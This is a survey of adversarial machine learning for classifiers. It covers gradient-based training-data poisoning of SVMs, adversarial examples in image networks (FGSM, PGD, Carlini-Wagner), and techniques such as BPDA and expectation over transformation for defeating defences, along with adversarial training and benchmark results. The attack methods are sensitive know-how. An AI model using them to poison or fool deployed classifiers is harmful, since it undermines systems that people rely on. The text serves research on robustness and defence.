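The earlier poisoning attacks on spam filters and worm detectors relied on insight into a particular system. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead used a gradient to find a harmful training example. The attacker adds one example with features x_c and a fixed, usually wrong, label y_c. This creates two problems, one inside the other:

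- attacker (outer): choose x_c to maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ g(xₖ)) over a set of validation examples
- learner (inner): choose g to minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) over the training examples, including the poisoned one

The vector w holds the classifier's weights. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)), is zero when an example is on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap, and it grows as the score gets worse. The attacker measures it on untampered examples because the aim is to make the model fail on ordinary data. Researchers call the attacker's task a bilevel problem, and it arises with any learner that minimises a loss.

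An attacker could find the gradient by retraining the model after a tiny change to each feature of x_c, but a 784-pixel image would require 784 rounds of training per step. The optimality conditions of the inner problem let the attacker compute the gradient without this repeated retraining.

The method is easier to see in a much simpler learner, with one parameter w, that minimises the sum of (w − xᵢ)² over 99 clean numbers and one poisoned number x_c. At the minimum, the derivative is zero, so the sum of (w − xᵢ) over all 100 numbers is zero, and it must stay zero when x_c moves. Differentiating this condition with respect to x_c gives 100 · dw/dx_c − 1 = 0, so w moves by 0.01 for each unit that the attacker moves x_c. The attacker can calculate this without retraining the learner. Multiplying dw/dx_c by the rate at which the validation loss changes with w gives the attacker's gradient.

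For an SVM, the conditions depend on where each training example lies. As Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, examples safely outside the gap have α = 0, and examples that violate it have α = C. Those exactly on its edge have a weight between 0 and C and satisfy yᵢ g(xᵢ) = 1. In addition, the sum of αᵢyᵢ over all examples must be zero. If the poisoned point moves so slightly that no example changes group, these equations still hold after the move. Differentiating them gives:

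Q_ss α′ + Q′_sc α_c + y_s b′ = 0

y_sᵀ α′ = 0

A prime marks the rate of change as the poisoned point moves in a given direction. The letter s stands for the examples on the edge and c for the poisoned point, and each entry of Q is Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). These are ordinary linear equations for α′ and b′, the response of the trained SVM. For each validation example k with a positive loss, the loss then changes at the rate

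−(Q_ks α′ + Q′_kc α_c + y_k b′)

Adding these rates gives the slope of the attacker's objective in that direction. The attack copies an example from one class, gives the copy the other class's label, and moves it a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then retrains the SVM and repeats the calculation. If the poisoned point lands safely outside the gap, α_c becomes zero, which makes every term in the gradient zero, and the attack stops making progress.

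Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested a poisoning attack on pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images. In the runs they show, adding one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts with a copied image that has the wrong label, then alters it. The unaltered copy did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the optimisation. Adding more poisoned images steadily raised the average error, although results varied widely between runs.

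These figures come from very small training sets, in which one image makes up about 1% of the data. The attacker also knew all the training data and controlled the label of the added image. A spammer usually can't choose the label, because recipients decide whether to mark a message as spam. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov suggested that an attacker without the training data could use a surrogate set from a similar source. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, found that most later black-box poisoning attacks relied on surrogates.

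An effective poisoned example has to differ from the rest of the data, so defenders can try to remove outliers or use training methods that limit the influence of any one example. Biggio and Roli list both approaches. The nested formulation also applies beyond SVMs. In 2019, researchers used it for attacks on whole graphs, computing gradients through the training process.

### Robust classification of linked items

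The nesting can also be reversed, so that the learner solves the outer problem and prepares for the worst attack in the inner one. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) did this for models that classify linked items, such as web pages, together. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) lists it among the few early studies of attacks on graph data.

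Their model, an associative Markov network, scores each possible set of labels and chooses the set with the highest score. The score is the sum of how well each item's attributes fit its label, plus a bonus for each linked pair with the same label. Suppose the words on page A favour spam by 0.5 points, and A links to pages B and C, whose words each favour spam by 1 point. The bonus is 0.8 points per pair. If an attacker changes B and C so that their words favour the legitimate class by 1 point each, labelling all three pages legitimate scores 3.6, while labelling only A as spam scores 2.5. The model therefore misclassifies A, even though the attacker did not change it.

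In training, the learner chooses weights w to minimise

½‖w‖² + C · max [h(w, x′, y′) − h(w, x′, y) + Δ(y′, y)]

Here h is the total score, y is the correct set of labels, and Δ counts how many labels in y′ are wrong. The maximum covers every alternative set of labels y′ and every set of attributes x′ the attacker could produce. The learner tries to make the correct labels outscore the alternatives by a wide enough margin, even after the worst permitted changes. Torkamani and Lowd wrote the inner maximisation as a linear program and replaced it with an equivalent minimisation, which turned the two nested problems into one convex problem that standard software can solve. With two classes, the solution is exactly optimal for this objective.

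Torkamani (2013), a project report with the same title, describes tests on artificial networks, political blogs and Reuters news articles. The attacker knew the weights of each model and could change up to 25% of the attributes. Under attack, the robust model consistently made fewer errors than the same model with ordinary training, and fewer than SVMs that ignored links. Preparing the model for an attacker who could change 20% of attributes raised its error rate on unattacked data by less than one percentage point for the artificial networks and news articles, and slightly reduced it for the blogs. The robust model's weights were also spread more evenly, as in the more robust spam filters.

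The tests also showed that links can make a model more vulnerable. With ordinary training, the network at first withstood attacks better than an SVM that was trained to resist changes to attributes but could not use links. Once the attacker had caused enough errors, however, the links spread them to other items, and on some of the blog data the network did worse than an ordinary SVM. Random changes to attributes had little effect on any of the models. Because maximising the error rate is too hard to compute in general, the attacks maximised a related loss, so they may understate the damage a stronger attacker could do.

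Torkamani and Lowd's attacker could change up to D binary attributes, across any of the items, after the model had been trained. *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI* (Lowd, 2016) gives the example of adding words to spam web pages or removing them. The attacker could not add or remove links. Torkamani called this an important limitation and expected that allowing link changes would almost certainly make the training problem non-convex. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (2020), Zhou and Vorobeychik later trained the same type of model against an attacker who could change links, replacing the exact problem with a convex upper bound.

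## Adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013 to 2019

While Biggio and colleagues were attacking malware detectors, another group, mostly at Google and New York University, found much the same weakness by accident. They were trying to find out what deep neural networks had learned. These networks stack many layers of simple units and had recently achieved the best results in image and speech recognition.

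### Looking for meaning and finding errors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that random combinations of units in the upper layers represented recognisable things just as well as single units did. This left little reason for the common belief that a single unit detects one particular thing.

They also searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to another class. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the altered images looked almost exactly like the originals. The search solved this problem for an image x and a chosen wrong class t:

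minimise c·‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, t), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the network assigns x′ to class t. The constant c determines how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, the change is too small to cause an error, and if it is too low, the change is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest change that causes the error. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate a function's curvature.

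They then tested whether the altered images would also fool other networks. They split the MNIST training images of handwritten digits in half and trained small networks on each half. The table shows how often images designed to fool one network also fooled another.

| Second network | Original changes | Changes enlarged by about 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same training images | 26% | 98% |
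| Same layer sizes, other half of the images | 6% | 43% |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes caused errors on only 2% to 3% of images. The smallest changes that fooled one network rarely fooled another trained on different data, but moderately larger ones often did. The errors therefore could not all be specific to one network, and an attacker without the target's training data could still use a surrogate network to craft adversarial examples.

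### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS was slow because each image required many gradient calculations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an attack that needs only one, based on an argument about linear models.

When an ℓ∞ limit allows each input value to change by at most ε, the worst change to a linear model's input moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, this shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

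An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose a model's weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker can change each input by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. If every change pushes the model's score in the same direction, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. This is why a model can stay accurate under random noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

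Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around the image and takes one step of the largest permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

This is the best attack on a linear model with two classes, and it approximates the best attack on other models. The table gives results for three models, including two maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

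| Model and data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax model, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is visible on a digit, though the digit remains readable. The CIFAR-10 figure uses rescaled pixel values. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a change of 0.007 made the network GoogLeNet classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, and a person could not see the change.

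### Repeated steps and random starts

A single large step can overshoot. Suppose an attacker can change one input by δ, up to a limit of 0.1. The margin is 0.05 − 2δ until δ reaches 0.04, then rises at the same rate. The gradient at the start correctly points toward increasing δ, but a single step to 0.1 raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.09. Three steps of 0.01 lower it to −0.01, so the classifier misclassifies the example.

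The basic iterative method therefore takes many small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and clip moves any input that exceeds the budget back to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started this procedure from a random point within the budget and often repeated it from several such points. Their version is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) found the name confusing, since the basic iterative method also projects its steps and differs only in where it starts.

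Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra work strengthens the attack on two networks that they had adversarially trained. The percentages show the networks' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
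| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

An evaluation that used only the one-step attack would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

PGD can stop at a point where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but not the highest within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment can't rule out a rare point with much higher loss that following gradients would not find.

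### Why the margin works better than cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change but replaced the loss. Their ℓ2 attack solves:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

In this version, c multiplies the second term, so a larger c gives more weight to causing the error. Suppose the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for truck, and the attacker wants the answer "truck". With κ = 0, f starts at 4 and reaches 0 when the truck logit equals the highest other logit. After that, the search can lower the objective only by reducing the change. With κ = 10, f can keep falling until the truck logit leads by 10.

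Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective f on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST attacks. With random target classes, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three other objectives, based on probabilities, succeeded only about half the time.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to scale. In a network with two classes where the correct one leads by 14 logits, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that lead equals the probability of the wrong class, about 0.0000008. When the lead has shrunk to zero, the slope is 0.5. They measured a similar range in their networks, from about one millionth near the original image to one half near the adversarial one. No fixed c suits both ends, because a value large enough to start the search gives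 the size of the change too little weight later on. The slope of the margin with respect to the lead is 1 throughout, so a single c, which the attack finds by binary search, can balance the two terms.

The margin loss has a much smaller advantage over cross-entropy when an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, because the sign discards the gradient's scale. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both losses on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy fell to 46.8% with the margin loss and 45.8% with cross-entropy.

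Carlini and Wagner also accounted for rounding. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding can undo a very small change. When that happened, their attack adjusted pixels one at a time until the network misclassified the image again. On ImageNet, they could cause errors by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

An ℓ0 budget is harder to handle because the number of changed pixels is a whole number and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner ran their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixels that contributed least and barring the attack from changing them again. An earlier method by Papernot and colleagues instead starts from the original image and greedily changes the pixels that most favour the target class. The number of flipped edges in an attack on a graph also has no useful gradient.

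### Two communities and two tests

Many papers on deep learning treated the work of Szegedy and colleagues as the start of the subject. Carlini and Wagner credit them with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification, and Goodfellow and colleagues cite none of the earlier research on spam or malware. Biggio and Roli object that the field was about ten years old by then. Dalvi and colleagues had shown in 2004 that linear spam filters could be tricked, and Biggio and colleagues had published their gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers in 2013. In their view, deep learning researchers later rediscovered surrogate models and projected gradient steps, which that attack had already used.

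Deep learning researchers also have a good claim to the discovery. In the 2013 security paper, the altered handwritten digit had visibly changed, and the neural network under attack read about 100 keyword counts from PDF files. Its surrogate models were of the same type as their targets. Szegedy and colleagues found nearly invisible changes that fooled large image networks, and showed that the same changes could fool networks with different layers. Biggio and Roli themselves call the two lines of work parallel discoveries from different starting points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, cites both papers for the phenomenon. Security researchers have the earlier claim to evasion and to gradient attacks on nonlinear models, but fooling networks with nearly invisible changes to photographs was new.

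The different starting points also led to different tests. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand a network, so they looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error an attacker could cause within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The two tests can rank classifiers differently. Suppose the smallest successful changes to four images are 1, 1, 1 and 9 for classifier A, and 2 each for classifier B. A appears more robust on average, at 3 against 2. But an attacker limited to changes of 1.5 can fool A on three of the four images and B on none.

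Reporting all four distances instead of the average would solve this problem only for an attacker who knows the model exactly. The smallest successful change stops just past the boundary, where the margin is barely below zero, so a slightly different network may still give the correct answer. Kurakin and colleagues point out that even rounding the pixels to 8 bits can sometimes defeat the L-BFGS attack. The enlarged changes in the MNIST experiment transferred far more often because they went further past the boundary, and Carlini and Wagner's κ lets an attacker choose how large a margin to aim for. An attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 gains nothing from changing it by less.

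### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against an early hypothesis that deep networks are so nonlinear that small pockets of error are scattered among the correct answers. When they moved an image along the direction of the sign attack and recorded the score of every class, the scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the errors filled one long stretch instead of isolated points. Averaging over several networks should also have removed the quirks of individual networks, but an attack on an average of twelve networks still caused errors on 91.1% of MNIST images.

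Networks also tend to make the same mistakes, which would be unlikely if each had its own random pockets of adversarial examples. When a deep maxout network and a linear softmax model both misclassified an image designed to fool the first, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is less linear, matched the maxout network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this explains much of the transfer between them.

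Tanay and Griffin (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed another in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They suggested that overfitting can tilt the boundary between classes so that it runs close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

Later evidence weakened the linear account. A network built from piecewise linear parts is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated where those regions begin and end. The path from an image to its sign-attack version crossed many regions, more than paths in random directions did. This contradicts the assumption that the network is a single linear function near the image. However, a path through many regions can still follow a fairly straight trend. Carlini and Wagner found a correlation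 above 0.9 between the distance travelled towards an adversarial example and the logit of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues also object that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Near-linearity explains why a single quick step works so well, but not why the model depends on such fragile directions.

Another explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier's errors form a cap containing 1% of them, about 98% of all inputs lie within 0.08 of an error, although two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart. A cap is the most favourable shape for the defender, so no classifier with that error rate could do better. Proofs of this kind apply only to certain distributions of data, and photographs do not cover a sphere evenly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that geometry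 can't be the full explanation, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections. They also discuss a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input, so a feature can be useful without being robustly useful.

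An example with two input numbers shows how this happens. Let the first average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the second average +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second number varies so little that it predicts the class better than the first. The most accurate classifier multiplies it by 400 before adding the two, and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who may change each number by 0.02 can shift the second number's average to that of the other class, and accuracy falls to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right about 84% of the time with or without the attack. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy without an attacker, so it leads to the classifier that relies on both numbers.

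To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 image, chose another class, and altered the image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to that class. Then they changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

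| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that learned from the visible features there would misclassify real photographs. If all dogs are labelled "cat", for example, it would call real dogs cats. The new network must therefore have learned to classify real photographs from the almost invisible alterations, and those made to the dogs must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. In the random version, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features, as Goh showed in a response to the paper.

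In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features by generating images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with substantial resistance to attack. When they generated the images from a normally trained network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

Fragile features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images in which each class was always changed to the same other class. When the same designs were trained normally, adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images.

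This explanation has exceptions, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the fragile features are, because they work well when a network learns from labels but poorly when it learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. This suggests that the features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than general properties of the objects.

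*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack with different causes. Some exploit fragile but predictive features, while others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that the first kind exists, and Nakkiran's examples are evidence for the second. Removing every fragile feature from the data would therefore still leave some attacks possible.

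## Defences for image classifiers and the adaptive attacks that tested them, 2015 to 2026

Most published defences for image classifiers have failed in a similar way. They stopped existing attacks from finding adversarial examples but did not remove those examples, and better attacks found them. Researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The main exception is adversarial training, which did make networks harder to fool.

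### Defensive distillation and ten detectors

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. The defender trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. The defender might train with T = 100 and then set T back to 1.

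To give confident predictions despite the division, the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit is 500 higher than the other. In training, the division shrinks this gap to 5, and the wrong class gets a probability of 0.7%. With T = 1, the gap stays at 500, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the image unchanged.

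The prediction depends only on which logit is highest, so multiplying every logit by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the logits directly and so kept a useful gradient. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attack succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test defences, Talluri (2026) traces the arms race between attacks and defences to this result.

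Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors by writing new loss functions for them. An attacker who knows how a detector scores an image can add that score to the loss, then search for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. Some of the ten failed even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner later regretted including this weaker test without a clearer warning, because other researchers cited it to justify testing their own defences only against uninformed attackers.

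### How a defence can hide its gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the thirteen defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Nine claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of those nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which made gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks cut the accuracy of six to about 0% and partly broke the seventh.

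A defence can obfuscate gradients on purpose or by accident. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: steps with no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large.

Rounding is a simple example of a step with no usable gradient. The toy classifier from the start has the margin 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1. If the defender rounds each input to the nearest tenth before classifying it, the margin at (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) is still 0.15, but moving any input by 0.01 no longer changes it. The gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient-based attack stops at once.

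The attacker can get around this with a differentiable substitute for the rounding step. The attacker runs the real defence, rounding included, to get the prediction, but calculates the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. This gives the undefended classifier's gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), whose signs show which way to move each number. Moving each by 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.26, 0.64), which the defence rounds to (0.4, 0.3, 0.6), and the margin falls to −0.20. Without rounding, the same change would have lowered it only to −0.06. At this input, rounding cancels changes smaller than 0.05. This slightly raises the smallest budget that works, from about 0.043 to about 0.05, but rounding helps the attacker beyond that.

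The technique's full name is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If g is the defence's processing step and f is the classifier, the attacker uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This works when g(x) is close to x. Defences that clean up an image usually return something close to the original, because the classifier still has to recognise the result. For the same reason, the substitute can replace a long loop that repeatedly adjusts the image before classification.

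Randomness calls for a different remedy. If the defence resizes or crops the image at random, each run gives a different gradient, and a step that helps in one run may hurt in the next. The attacker therefore runs the defence many times and follows the average:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ loss(θ, tᵢ(x′), y), for n random transformations t₁ to tₙ

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 400 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then right 98% of the time. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. The attacker needs more computing time, but the defender's randomness gives little other protection.

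### Adaptive attacks become the standard

Drawing on these failures, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the attacker in a test should know everything about the defence except a small secret that the defender could easily replace and that nobody could work out by querying the system. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. Fresh random numbers for each image qualify as a secret, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

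Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough to test a new defence, because their designers tuned them on older ones. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to work out why the new defence might stop current attacks and then design an attack that avoids that obstacle. Random testing can't replace this work, because an attacker looks for failures directly. A system that fails once in a billion tries has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests. The advice also applies to attackers, who need to test the specific claim made for a defence. If researchers claim that a defence resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

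Many researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a tailored one. Research on graph neural networks later followed much the same course.

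### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried another approach in 2014, which was to train on adversarial examples. Training on one-step attacks reduced a maxout network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues (2017) put the idea in a general form:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem and the learner solves the outer one, as in Torkamani and Lowd's work on linked web pages. Neither problem can be solved exactly for deep networks, so training alternates between them. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

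Mądry and colleagues trained their hardened CIFAR-10 network this way. Under a 20-step attack, it scored 45.8%, while an ordinary network of the same design scored 3.5%. On unaltered images, the ordinary network scored 95.2%, about eight points more than the hardened one.

The Mądry network's modest 45.8% has held up. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists the network at 44.04% against a much stronger set of attacks. Adversarial training uses gradients at every step and penalises the network for every error that PGD finds, so it does not depend on hiding gradients from the attacker. Mądry and colleagues had also tried hard to beat their own defence.

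The attack used in training has to be strong, however. A network trained on one-step attacks can learn to make the single step misleading while staying vulnerable to attacks that take smaller steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 12/255 classified 80% of ordinary images correctly, but none under a strong attack. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. Talluri describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues which found that TRADES can also hide gradients under certain training settings.

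### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for each defence takes time and makes results hard to compare. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses it to compare models, lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
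- Auto-PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, with a loss based on the margin.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

In its basic form, the margin-based loss corrects for the scale of the logits by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the result is 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, leaves the result at 0.5. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it guards against hidden gradients more generally. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients were probably misleading.

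An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration of why several attacks are better than one. Under ordinary PGD, a network still classified 29 of 50 images correctly. The first Auto-PGD attack reduced that to 27, and a second, using the margin-based loss, fooled the network on one more. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, they found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

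RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and generally accepts only defences that AutoAttack is likely to evaluate reliably. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop at inference. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules often just obstruct gradient attacks, although they make an exception for methods with proofs of robustness, such as randomised smoothing.

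A fixed set of attacks still gives only an upper limit on robustness, so RobustBench also records any stronger result anyone finds. K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences broken in 2020, keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. RobustBench lists a model of this type at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but more runs of two of the same attacks reduced this to 7.40%. The adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16%. Talluri also mentions a newer general-purpose attack, by Guo and colleagues, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

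### The best robust and clean accuracies

The table gives the leading results on RobustBench, with results from two kinds of test for MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network. Each pixel can change by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model and test | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
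| Most robust model, best known attack | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | 93.60% | 75.28% | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| MeanSparse, best known attack | 93.60% | 73.10% | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it names MeanSparse the most robust model on both datasets. RobustBench also takes adaptive attacks into account, which lowers MeanSparse's figures and puts it below the leaders. The lower figures are the better estimates. Bunzel also notes that the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so more recent models may do better.

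MeanSparse replaces a network's internal values with their averages when the two are close. Like rounding, this makes the output flat in places, which an attacker can get around by using a differentiable substitute. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but this stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original. Another network appeared to improve from 71.07% to 72.08%, but fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. A different addition, based on differential equations, seemed to raise a third network's robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the new one reduced it to 64.20%. In all three cases, the remaining robustness came from the network's adversarial training.

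Most of the rise from 44% to almost 74% on CIFAR-10 came with larger networks and more training data. Adding unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images helped one 2019 model reach 59.53%. A 2023 model trained on 50 million artificial images reached 70.69%, and the current leader used 300 million. An attacker can still fool the best network on more than a quarter of the test images within the budget of 8/255.

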